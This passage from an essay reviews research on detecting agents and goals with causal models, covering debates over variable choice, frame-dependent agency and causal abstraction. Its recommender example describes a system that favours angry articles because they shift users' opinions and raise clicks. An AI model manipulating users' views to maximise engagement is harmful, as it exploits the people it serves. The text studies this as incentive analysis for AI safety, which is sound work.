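Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by a different convention, which is a change to the mechanism of T, or if people measured temperature on a different scale, which is a change to the mechanism of C. But if the thermometer no longer affected whether the reading was correct, the designer would have no reason to care about the workshop's conventions. So only the edge from the mechanism of C is terminal. The algorithms label B a decision, C a utility and T a chance variable.

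Another modeller leaves out the blueprint and includes only T and C. If people switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the workshop would make a different thermometer, so the mechanism of T responds to the mechanism of C. The algorithms now label T as the decision and C as the utility.

This is consistent with the full model, which has no arrow from the mechanism of C to the mechanism of T, because "the mechanism of T" refers to different things in the two models. In the full model, it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, and the workshop follows the blueprint whatever scale people use. In the model without the blueprint, it is the distribution of thermometers that get made, which depends on both the designer's choice and the workshop's work. The experimenter can't hold the designer's choice fixed because it isn't one of the chosen variables, so the designer's response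 to the new scale shows up as a response in the thermometer.

The last modeller includes the blueprint B and the thermometer T but not whether the reading is correct. The designer still responds to the workshop's conventions, and T has no effects in the model to cut. The algorithms therefore label B a decision and T a utility, just as they labelled the mouse's position a utility when the cheese was missing.

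| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | What the mechanism of T is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T, C | B | C | How the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer |
| T, C | T | C | Which thermometers get made |
| B, T | B | T | How the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. Kenton and colleagues think all three models are reasonable. The second fits because somebody decided to produce a certain kind of thermometer so that it would give correct readings. The third fits because we may well say that a designer chose a blueprint that would produce the right kind of thermometer.

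I think the best support for this view comes from how people explain actions in everyday life. If someone asks what a thermometer's designer was trying to do, "make a thermometer with a Celsius scale" and "get correct readings" are both good answers, and nobody would treat them as rival theories.

The number of agents can also depend on the variables. The algorithms find two agents in the actor-critic system when the critic's ratings are among the variables. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph of the same system with a single agent, which they call accurate but less detailed. If the critic's variables are missing, the experimenter can't hold the critic fixed while changing how rewards come about. The critic learns the new rewards and the actor follows its new ratings, so the system looks from outside like one agent choosing actions to get reward. The coarser graph gives a better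 safety analysis with existing tools because it shows the system trying to influence the world and its reward.

### What a claim of agency takes for granted

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the claim from one method to agency in general. They argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one, Jonathan Richens, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

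Abel and colleagues take their account of agency largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). On this account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that judging each of these properties requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply.

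Their example for the boundary comes from Niels Bohr. A stick that a person is using can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network and random number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. Some important quantities, such as the optimal policy, can change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other properties, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about.

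To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, where the movement starts outside the wall. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' method, which they say determines roughly this property, and quote its 2023 journal version as saying that the discovery of an agent is relative to a choice of variables. They conclude that in some cases using one plausible set of variables leads to identifying an agent, while using another leads to refuting its presence.

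The thermometer example doesn't support the view that agents exist only relative to chosen variables, because all three models contain an agent. The umbrella example does fit that view, since the algorithms found no agent when the only variables were the choice and the rain. But that seems to me a poor reason to say that the person's agency depends on the list of variables. The person did the same things under both lists, and the shorter one left the experimenter unable to detect a decision.

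MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example, using a model that contains only Mr Jones's sprinkler and the greenness of his grass. They say that if the sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to that frame, though he might have it in others, since he could still walk around his garden. He could no longer affect the grass, but we can say this without making his agency relative to anything.

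The argument about goals is that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. Similarly, when inferring rewards from behaviour, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

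This argument is stronger against methods that only observe a system than against methods that experiment on it. The 2022 algorithms would not assign a goal to the rock or the broken thermostat, because neither adapts. Abel and colleagues could fairly reply that treating adaptation as the mark of a goal is itself one of the commitments they mean. But that commitment isn't arbitrary, because it rules out cases like the rock in the pipe.

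Their last argument is that a policy mapping each input to an action can be said to adapt, because its output varies with its input, or never to adapt, because it is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. In the 2022 method, whoever sorts the variables into object-level and mechanism variables decides which description applies. This seems to me the best of the four arguments as applied to that method, because the algorithms take the sorting as given, and the sorting can determine whether they find an agent.

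Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not formally define a reference frame or prove their main claim, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They mention preferring frames with more predictive or explanatory power as one option.

Their individual arguments also don't fully support their conclusion. Most are about "many" or "nearly all" systems, or are that certain cases exist. Some systems, perhaps including humans, could still count as agents in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. Measuring agency in those systems would still require a frame, but the choice among those frames wouldn't affect the answer.

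### Goals that can always be described more finely

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about goals. They argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system. One of their main targets is the numerical measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed in 2024.

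One problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise is granularity. Suppose we find that a mouse has the goal of eating the cheese. We may still not know whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later, or whether it wants cheese at all or just to stop being hungry. In general, we can describe a goal by a list of propositions that the agent is trying to make true, and we can always add another. They say it is very hard to distinguish an agent with the shorter list from one with the longer list.

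But experiments could answer many of their questions. To learn whether any piece of cheese would do, we could swap the piece and see whether the mouse still runs after it. We would need a variable for which piece is there, which the 2022 method doesn't require us to include. Granularity does mean that any finite variable set leaves some goals indistinguishable, but the mouse may still prefer one of them to another.

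Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment to challenge the idea that researchers could identify a system's goal from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this is because different weights can implement the same goal, so goals leave no unique trace. They acknowledge that the result may instead reflect the kind of classifier used. I think someone could tell the networks apart by testing them on both tasks, so the experiment is evidence about one way of looking for goals and provides little evidence about whether there are goals to find.

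They don't think that measures of goal-directedness are fundamentally misguided, and they are open to treating them as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions up front and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather simulate many interacting agents and watch what happens, which avoids having to define a goal. But whoever builds a simulation still has to decide what to include and what to record.

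### Whether a relative property can be objective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to the whole approach in a footnote about Abel and colleagues. They say that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it becomes a property of a perspective and can no longer serve as an objective feature of a system.

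Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so earlier inputs affect later responses, but the rule for combining inputs stays fixed. In Class III systems, that rule changes with the system's own activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but don't claim that all of them are.

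It isn't clear that this avoids frames. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as examples of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as examples of Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat switches a heater fully on or off. In the thermostat they simulate, the switching follows a signal that doesn't depend on the input, which is a modeling choice.

The line between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. Their Class III device is an electrical component whose sensitivity slowly adjusts to its past activity according to fixed equations. If we count the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state, the rule is fixed and the device belongs in Class II. The slow changes are real and measurable, but someone has to decide whether to count them as changes to the rule or to the state. Abel and colleagues describe the same choice in their argument about adaptation.

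A better reply to the objection is that a property can be both relative and objective. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is objectively moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground.

Commenters on the blog post *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, applied this idea to causal models. One reader complained that the post ignored the observer who divides the world into parts. Someone defending the post answered that the variables are a reference frame, and that each needs a well-defined way to measure it and to set it. They argued that causality is then objective, because anyone who does the same experiment will get results from the same distribution.

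The reader replied with a story about a sprinkler that should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube that looks violet, but its paint is a fine mixture of red and blue, and the sensor doesn't register it as violet. The sprinkler stays off, and a week later the grass is dead. The defender answered that the owner and the sensor were measuring different variables. The defender added that this problem affects natural language just as much as causal models, and that it usually seems manageable in practice if people check their sensors and use words in the same way. Both thought it might become serious with superintelligent systems.

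*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines an agent relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. The paper argues that this does not make agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because its claims compare systems under the same choices.

I think this reply answers Kagan and colleagues' objection. The actor-critic system shows that a graph can be wrong even if agents exist only relative to chosen variables. When those variables include both the action and the critic's ratings, a graph with the critic as the only agent is wrong.

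### Correct labels that lead to different predictions

The comparison with velocity is limited, though. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a velocity from one frame to the other and back, but not all of the thermometer models can be converted this way, which matters when something changes.

Suppose the designer's country switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and the designer hears about it. The full model predicts a new blueprint, because the old one would now produce a thermometer that reads 20 in a room where people expect 68. The model that leaves out the correctness of the reading predicts the same blueprint, because according to that model, the designer wants a particular kind of thermometer and the workshop hasn't changed. Both models described the designer equally well before the switch, but only the full model predicts the next blueprint correctly.

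A defender of the relativity view could say that the smaller model made no prediction about this case, because the scale of measurement isn't in its frame and its labels apply only while the scale stays the same. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that we can use a goal in a frame to predict what an agent will do only while everything outside the frame stays the same. Kenton and colleagues want to find goal-directed systems partly because their behaviour can go wrong in conditions that the designers didn't anticipate. A goal with this restriction is of little use for anticipating such failures, especially since the modeller may not know what the frame leaves out.

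The model without the blueprint correctly predicts that a new scale will lead to a new thermometer, but it doesn't show who has to be told about the scale for that to happen. Someone relying on this model could easily tell only the workshop, which would achieve nothing because the workshop follows the blueprint.

So the three frames are not equally good, even if the labels in each are reasonable. From the full model, we can work out that the designer will behave like someone who wants a Celsius thermometer for as long as people use Celsius, but we can't work out the full model from the smaller one. This gives us a reason other than taste to prefer the full model, and it fits Abel and colleagues' suggestion about predictive power. But it doesn't let us rank every pair of frames, because each of the two smaller models can represent a change that the other can't. Formal rules for comparing variable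 sets might do better.

The full model may also be incomplete. Perhaps the designer wants correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell. If we added sales to the variables, the correctness of the reading would become a chance variable. A defender of the relativity view could argue that there is always a further goal to add, so "utility" only means the last thing of value that someone happened to record.

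In some systems the chain of goals does seem to end. One example is a program that trains a policy to get a high reward. If the developers plan to delete the final scores instead of publishing them, but leave the program alone, training will produce the same policy. The program responds to changes in how rewards come about but not to anything that happens because of them, whether or not the reward is among the chosen variables.

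If we include the developers in the system, the chain continues, because they chose the reward for some purpose. The answer therefore still depends on where we draw the system's boundary. This is unsurprising, because moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about, and different systems can have different goals. Leaving the reward off the list of variables, however, changes the answer about the same system.

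## The view that choosing the variables is the hard part left undone

If omitting a variable can change the result, then the person who chooses the variables does part of the discovery. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms work out the structure among given variables "but not how to choose them". Some readers thought this left most of the work to the modeller. They also objected to the sorting of variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, which the algorithms take as given too.

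### A reflex, an ant and a belief

Ryan Carey raised the problem of sorting in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. He knew the field from the inside. He had co-written the 2021 paper behind the recommender example, and the authors thank him for comments on theirs. (He warned that he had read it months earlier and might have details wrong.)

Carey accepts that the definition works once someone has neatly divided the variables. But a physical system isn't already divided into variables, so someone has to decide what counts as its policy and which influences on that policy represent the effects of the system's actions. These influences can only be representations, because an action can't change the policy that produced it. The mouse goes right because of something in its head that represents the cheese, not because of the cheese it is about to eat.

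Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate any belief the ant has about the coming battle must be before it counts. He doubted that these questions have right answers. He thought the paper brought some conceptual clarity, but mostly made clear how hard it is to identify agents.

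Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables. He attributed the ant's decision to evolution, as he had with the reflex. This answer requires choosing whether to treat the species or the individual ant as the thing that adapts. For the species, the decision rule is the instinct to fight, and the experiment is to breed ants for many generations in colonies where fighting doesn't protect the queen. For the individual ant, the decision rule is whatever the ant can still revise, and the experiment is to let one ant find out that fighting doesn't help. The two experiments could easily give different results.

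### Deriving the mechanisms from a repeated game

Everitt's main reply was that Appendix B of the paper gives a natural division to anyone who knows the object-level variables of a repeated game. The appendix's example is a bandit algorithm, which learns from one round which lever to pull in the next. He thought the appendix should have been much more prominent in the paper.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward with probability a and the right lever with probability b. The program pulls a lever at random in round one. In round two, it pulls the same lever again if it got a reward and switches if it didn't.

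The construction begins with four object-level variables, the lever and the reward in each of two rounds, and gives each a mechanism. The round-two policy depends on the round-one lever and reward, so arrows run from object-level variables into a mechanism. Any such arrow makes Algorithm 1 stop with an error.

The next step is to marginalise the first round, which means dropping its lever and reward from the graph while keeping their influence. The program pulls the left lever in round two if it pulled left and won, or pulled right and lost:

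P(left in round two) = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½(1 + a − b)

The probability is 80% when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and it falls to 20% if the levers swap payouts. The direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy represents this dependence.

Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then leaves the lever, the reward, their two mechanisms and that arrow. The arrow is terminal because the reward affects nothing further and, if the choice of lever stops mattering, a = b and the formula gives 50% whatever the payout. The algorithms therefore label the lever a decision and the reward a utility.

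The result depends on how the program learns. If it always starts with the left lever, the probability that it pulls left in round two is a. The program still responds to the payout when both levers pay equally, so the arrow isn't terminal and the algorithms find no agent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither program plays optimally. After enough rounds, a good learner's choices would no longer depend on which lever it pulled first.

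Appendix B answers part of Carey's objection. Given the lever and the reward, the modeller doesn't have to decide separately what the policy is, because the policy is whatever fixes the choice of lever in each round. But the modeller still has to know that the lever and the reward are the relevant variables, where one round ends and the next begins, and which variables correspond across rounds. If they record only the lever, the construction produces one mechanism with nothing to respond to. The construction is also little help with the ant, because the ant's life has no obvious rounds.

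In a long critique of the paper, Roman Leventov questioned whether rounds separate the two kinds of variable even when the rounds are easy to identify. People can change their policy in response to a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. For example, a negotiator who hears an insult may stop looking for a deal at all. The insult is an ordinary event within the round, yet it changes the policy, so the graph needs an arrow from the event to the policy, which Algorithm 1 rejects. The modeller could make the graph acceptable by using shorter rounds or by treating "walk out if insulted" as part of one fixed rule, but has to choose between them.

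### Mechanisms that nobody can change

Leventov's broader complaint is that the division between object-level and mechanism variables is arbitrary, since object-level variables are just the ones that somebody put in the object-level graph. He supports this with the paper's own examples. Kenton and colleagues say that an earlier paper by Langlois and Everitt caused confusion by drawing a policy as an ordinary variable. But Leventov thinks the system's model of the user in their recommender example is clearly a mechanism, and they draw it as an ordinary variable too.

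He also argues that if people can't intervene on a mechanism and know it only through the variable it governs, the mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination and could be anything. He would treat such mechanisms as beliefs and reverse the arrows. For example, the mouse learns how slippery the floor is by slipping, so the arrow should run from its position to its belief about the ice.

The claim that such a mechanism could be anything is too strong. Someone who only watches the mouse can count how often it slips, and a model that puts this at 10% is wrong if the mouse slips a quarter of the time. But if the mouse always chooses right, watching it doesn't show what would happen if it chose left, so that part of the mechanism is a guess. The theorem doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that the experimenter can set every mechanism. Leventov noticed that the paper's advice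 to be clear about how to intervene on mechanisms comes close to his own view.

Reversing the arrows confuses the ice with a belief about the ice. Salting the floor changes how often the mouse slips, but persuading the mouse that the floor is salted does not. Still, the objection does expose that a mechanism intervention changes the world and the agent's knowledge of it together. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse never finds out, the mouse's rule won't change, and it may look like a system with no goal. The rule will change if the experimenter only fools the mouse into thinking the cheese has moved. Telling these cases apart requires a variable for what the mouse believes, which brings back Carey's question about what counts as a belief.

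The sorting doesn't always affect the verdict, though. Another reader imagined a network that is trained to find cheese and then frozen. It detects where the cheese is and steps towards it. When the cheese moves, the network changes direction, which could count as adapting or as following one fixed rule. If the experimenter then puts the network in the right-hand square whichever way it steps, it will still step towards the cheese, even though its steps no longer matter. The algorithms would need its response to the cheese's location to disappear in that case, so they find no agent under either description.

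How the variables are sorted does determine whether a language model counts as an agent if the model revises its plans when it reads about a change in its world. Such a model might also notice that its moves had stopped having any effect, and stop adjusting them.

### One recommender, two conclusions

The paper's recommender example shows that even an agreed list of variables can leave an important question open. The five variables are a user's initial opinion, the system's model of that opinion, the content it recommends, the user's later opinion and the predicted number of clicks. In the 2021 analysis, the design counted as safe because no arrow leads from the later opinion to the predicted clicks, which the system maximises.

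Whether that is right depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the system can recommend calm articles, which users click on 30% of the time, or angry ones. Users click on 20% of angry articles at first, but those who adopt the angry point of view click on 60%. If half of the people who see angry articles adopt it, their average click rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If one in ten does, it is 24%.

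| Source of the predictions | Half come round | One in ten comes round |
|---|---|---|
| A model fitted to past clicks | Angry 40%, calm 30%: recommends angry | Angry 24%, calm 30%: recommends calm |
| A formula using only the initial opinion | Angry 20%, calm 30%: recommends calm | Angry 20%, calm 30%: recommends calm |

In the first row, the system recommends angry articles because they change people's opinions, and would stop if they didn't. In the second, its recommendations don't depend on how easily people change their minds. The two systems have the same five variables and the same arrows, and differ only in whether the mechanism of the predicted clicks responds to the mechanism of the later opinion. Kenton and colleagues think the system intended in the 2021 paper was probably something like the second, although fitting a model to past clicks is common in practice. They conclude that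 the standard analysis of incentives is reliable only when decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms respond to other mechanisms.

This example supports the critics only in part. The two rows describe different systems, and an experimenter could tell them apart by changing how easily users change their minds, collecting new clicks, refitting the predictions and checking whether the recommendations changed. The ambiguity is in the original graph, and the method removes it. But an experimenter who changed the users and kept the old fitted model would see no change in either system, and would wrongly conclude that the first doesn't respond to how easily users change their minds. The list of variables doesn't settle whether refitting is part of how the predictions are produced, so someone has to decide that it is.

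### What an experiment in principle can settle

Everitt thinks that knowing what experiment would settle a question helps people think clearly even if they can't run it, so his defence of the paper doesn't depend on anyone being able to run the algorithms on an arbitrary system. When a reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, he conceded that he had gone slightly too far in calling practical algorithms almost irrelevant, and said it does matter that experiments could detect agents in principle. But he did not think a program could yet list all the agents in an environment, and he said automatic discovery had never been the purpose of these diagrams.

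The paper makes a somewhat more ambitious claim, that the algorithms "open a path to automatic inference of game graphs". The condition about a given set of variables came after the forum post, in the 2023 abstract, and Kenton and colleagues don't say there whether the comments prompted it.

Everitt's defence works well when people agree on the variables but disagree about the labels. This was the case in Christiano's puzzle about the actor-critic system, and imagining the experiments was enough to resolve it. The defence works badly for the ant, because people disagree about which variables to experiment on. The criticism is therefore weaker for software whose code already names an action and a reward than for an animal or the inside of a trained network, where nobody starts with a list of variables. Even the software's code may not name every variable that matters.

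*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, an essay on interpretability research, goes further and asks what intervention people mean when they say that an attention head, a small component of a language model, causes the model to be truthful. Researchers also disagree about whether to explain a model's reasoning in terms of tokens, sentences or longer steps, and the essay argues that this is a matter of subjective judgement with no technical answer. The 2022 paper's critics show only that the algorithms need someone to list the variables, sort them and decide what may adapt. People might still have good reasons for preferring some choices to others.

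The reader who imagined the frozen network also suggested a case that shows how much the algorithms depend on a convenient choice of variables. In a world like that of the video game *Minecraft*, the variables could be the colour of each location at each moment. No location is an agent, because players move. But a player's policy affects how the colour changes at every location the player might visit, so the mechanisms of all those locations may change if the player adapts to a new reward. The reader guessed that the algorithms would label everything an agent. Nobody has worked the case out, but it is hard to see how the algorithms could give the right answer when no variable represents a player.

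A modeller would avoid the problem by using variables such as "where the player is", each of which summarises many locations. But vast numbers of summaries are possible, and most would be useless. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes that a summary is a good variable if it has the same effects however the underlying details produce it.

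## The view that causal abstraction can say which variable sets are acceptable

That proposal points to a middle position, where there may be no uniquely right variable set but there could still be rules for accepting some sets and rejecting others. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested informal rules for this, and causal abstraction makes one of them precise.

### Informal rules

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has made it, the world determines which equations between the variables are correct. An engineer may blame a traffic accident on the road design, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate it. But a lawyer who blames faulty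 brakes has to justify the model in court, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it.

One legitimate criticism of a variable set is that it can't express a difference that matters. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering treats the throws identically, so it can't show that Suzy's rock shattered the bottle. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle solves this. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) concludes that a model needs variables describing how the cause produces its effect, and adds that the story doesn't determine which variables to use.

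Kenton and colleagues say that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. Following Halpern and Hitchcock, they also say that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Otherwise, the leave-one-out procedure can call for impossible experiments. If a model contained both the exact number on a screen and whether that number is at least 2, the procedure would call for an experiment in which the number is 3 and also less than 2.

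These rules identify badly formed variables but not a missing one. The mouse's choice and its position are logically independent, have exhaustive values and are easy to measure and change, so the variable set without the cheese satisfies the rules. The only advice that would lead a modeller to include the cheese is that variables should represent the aspects of the environment we are concerned with, including those that are inherently valuable. To follow that advice, the modeller would already have to know what the mouse values.

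The philosopher James Woodward is more optimistic about finding general criteria. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. He favours variables that people can measure and manipulate, and ones whose causal relationships stay stable when circumstances change. He accepts that the right choice depends on the goal of the inquiry, but thinks that, given a goal, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. For example, if the goal is to predict what the mouse will do after someone moves the cheese, a model without the cheese is worse for anyone with that goal.

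Others doubt that such criteria are sufficient. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's earlier account of causal explanation doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables. She argues that it therefore either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or systematically recommends explanations that are too abstract. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead justifies choices by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. That could justify leaving out cheese when an experimenter has no way to detect it, but it wouldn't make the reported goal correct.

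The most promising rule here concerns ambiguous interventions. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* argues that the ambiguity Spirtes and Scheines described makes total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause of heart disease. Applying this rule requires comparing total cholesterol with the more detailed variables that make it up.

### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction formalizes that comparison. A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it predicts the same effects of interventions.

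Suppose a room is at 15 degrees and has two heaters, each of which adds 3 degrees when on. The detailed model has a variable for each heater and one for the temperature. The simple model replaces the two heater variables with N, the number of heaters that are on. If N is 1, the room reaches 18 degrees, whichever heater is on. An experimenter can therefore switch heaters in the detailed model and then count how many are on, or set N to that number in the simple model, and the predicted temperature is the same.

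Now suppose one heater adds 2 degrees and the other adds 4. Setting N to 1 could produce 17 or 19 degrees, so the simple model has no single correct answer. The modeller could replace N with the total heat output, which always gives the right temperature, or keep N and consider only interventions that turn on the weaker heater first. N = 1 then always means 17 degrees and N = 2 always means 21. So whether N is acceptable depends partly on which interventions the simple model has to cover.

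For cholesterol, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* recommends using LDL and HDL as separate variables, which is the equivalent of the first repair.

### Abstraction in models with agents

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to models with agents. They ask when a group counts as a collective agent, as when people say that a country wants something. They ascribe agency to a group when its joint behaviour can be predicted by treating it as rational and goal-directed. The question matters for AI safety because several simple systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has.

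Their definition of a mechanised abstraction compares two models that both have object-level and mechanism variables. The modeller assigns each coarse variable a group of one or more detailed variables, without overlaps. Some detailed variables may belong to no group. The modeller then supplies one function that translates detailed values into coarse values, and another that translates detailed mechanism interventions into coarse ones. The second function need not cover every detailed intervention. For every intervention y that it does cover, the two models must agree:

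distribution of the translated detailed values under y = distribution of the coarse values under the translation of y

The detailed and coarse models must also agree when nobody intervenes. If a game has several equilibria, each with its own distribution, the whole sets of distributions must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of a coarse mechanism is the translation of some detailed setting.

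To test for an agent in this framework, the modeller picks a variable and proposes a utility function as its goal. The variable counts as an agent for that function if its rule maximises expected utility in every setting of the other mechanisms, though the framework also allows other standards of rationality. The proposed goal needs no node of its own, because it is a function of variables already in the model.

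A non-trivial agent's behaviour must change in some circumstances. This requirement excludes variables that never adapt, but it doesn't exclude constant utility functions, which fit any behaviour and predict nothing. The predicted clicks in the recommender example adapt to changes in the users, so they would formally count as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Calling something an agent in this framework is therefore informative only if its utility function is informative.

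### The actor-critic system

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues called the single-agent graph of the actor-critic system accurate but gave no proof. Jørgensen and colleagues use the framework to prove that this graph is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its one agent maximises reward.

In their version, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, the action affects whether the system ends up in state 0 or 1, and the state affects the chance of a reward. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. Rewards arrive 10% of the time in state 0 and 90% of the time in state 1. An accurate critic rates the actions at their expected rewards:

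action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor follows the higher rating and chooses action 1. The table shows what happens if the two states then swap their chances of reward.

| Situation | Rating of action 0 | Rating of action 1 | Choice | Actual chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 | 66% |
| Swapped rewards, critic relearns | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0 | 74% |
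| Swapped rewards, critic held fixed | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 | 34% |

The last row shows that the actor isn't maximising reward, since it keeps choosing the worse action when the critic's ratings stay the same. The critic isn't maximising reward either, because its objective is to make its ratings accurate, and correctly predicting a low reward meets that objective as well as correctly predicting a high one.

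The coarse model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and drops the critic and both components' utilities. The core of the proof is that "choose the higher-rated action" and "choose the action with the higher expected reward" give the same choice for every combination of probabilities, because the critic's ratings equal the expected rewards. The translations leave the remaining variables unchanged, so every coarse setting has a detailed counterpart.

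The proof relies on a critic that rates both actions correctly. The critic's stated goal doesn't guarantee this, because its score depends only on its rating of the action that the actor takes. After the swap, a critic that rated action 1 correctly at 0.34 and action 0 wrongly at 0.10 would never lose score for its mistake. The actor would keep choosing action 1, and neither component could do better by its own standard. But the system as a whole would be missing out on a 74% chance of reward, so the single-agent model would be wrong.

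The coarse model also can't predict what happens if somebody tampers with the critic. This doesn't matter when we only want to know how the system will respond to new rewards, but anyone worried about tampering needs the detailed model.

### Groups that do and don't behave as one agent

The 2022 algorithms always merge two agents with the same goal into one, but Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which this is a mistake. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The detailed model therefore has two equilibria and the single-agent model only one, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each agent correctly assumes, when choosing, that the other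 will adapt to its choice.

Their experiments on voting consider larger groups. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the largest country having 412 and the smallest 99. Each country votes on its pollution level q, and Q is the total for the world. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The experimenters intervene by lowering each citizen's a, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. The detailed model finds the equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, and with coefficients A, B and D. Setting the derivative of that utility to zero gives the country's best choice:

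q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. The researchers assumed that interventions change only A/B. For two of the voting systems, they estimated a country's D/B by intervening on the other countries and observing how it responded. For the third, they used an average over the country's citizens. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country, and tested the resulting pollution predictions on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

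| Voting system | How the country decides | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Maximises citizens' total utility, with payments that reward honest reporting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | Follows one randomly chosen citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

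The VCG result was predictable because the citizens' utilities add up to an expression of the same form, with A equal to the sum of their a's and likewise for B and D. The country is therefore exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from estimation. Only the sum of the 412 separate changes in the largest country matters, just as it didn't matter which of the two equal heaters was on.

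The median result is weaker evidence than it looks. Any pollution levels are the countries' best choices if A/B equals 2(q + (D/B)Q) for each country. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and can choose each country's A/B freely, so it could in principle fit any voting system whose results are a fixed function of those changes, even one in which a country pollutes more whenever its citizens want less. The formal definition is stricter because it lets the translation for each country use only the mechanisms assigned to that country. Training the network under that restriction would test whether a country responds to foreigners' preferences only through the world's total pollution, as the model implies.

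The model fails on the random dictator because the result depends on a draw that the model has no access to. Jørgensen and colleagues present the voting study as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism.

### Whether coarse-graining can create or remove agents

Kenton guesses that coarse-graining, the merging of variables into coarser ones, never creates an agent in a system without one and never removes every agent from a system that has some.

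Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that bears on the claim about creating agents. A variable in a coarse model isn't a non-trivial agent if the model is a strong mechanised abstraction, the model loses no detail about the variable's direct causes, and none of the detailed mechanisms behind the variable ever responds to another mechanism. Because the abstraction is strong, for each setting of the other coarse mechanisms there is a detailed intervention that produces it. The mechanisms behind the variable stay the same under all of these interventions, so the variable always depends on its causes in the same way.

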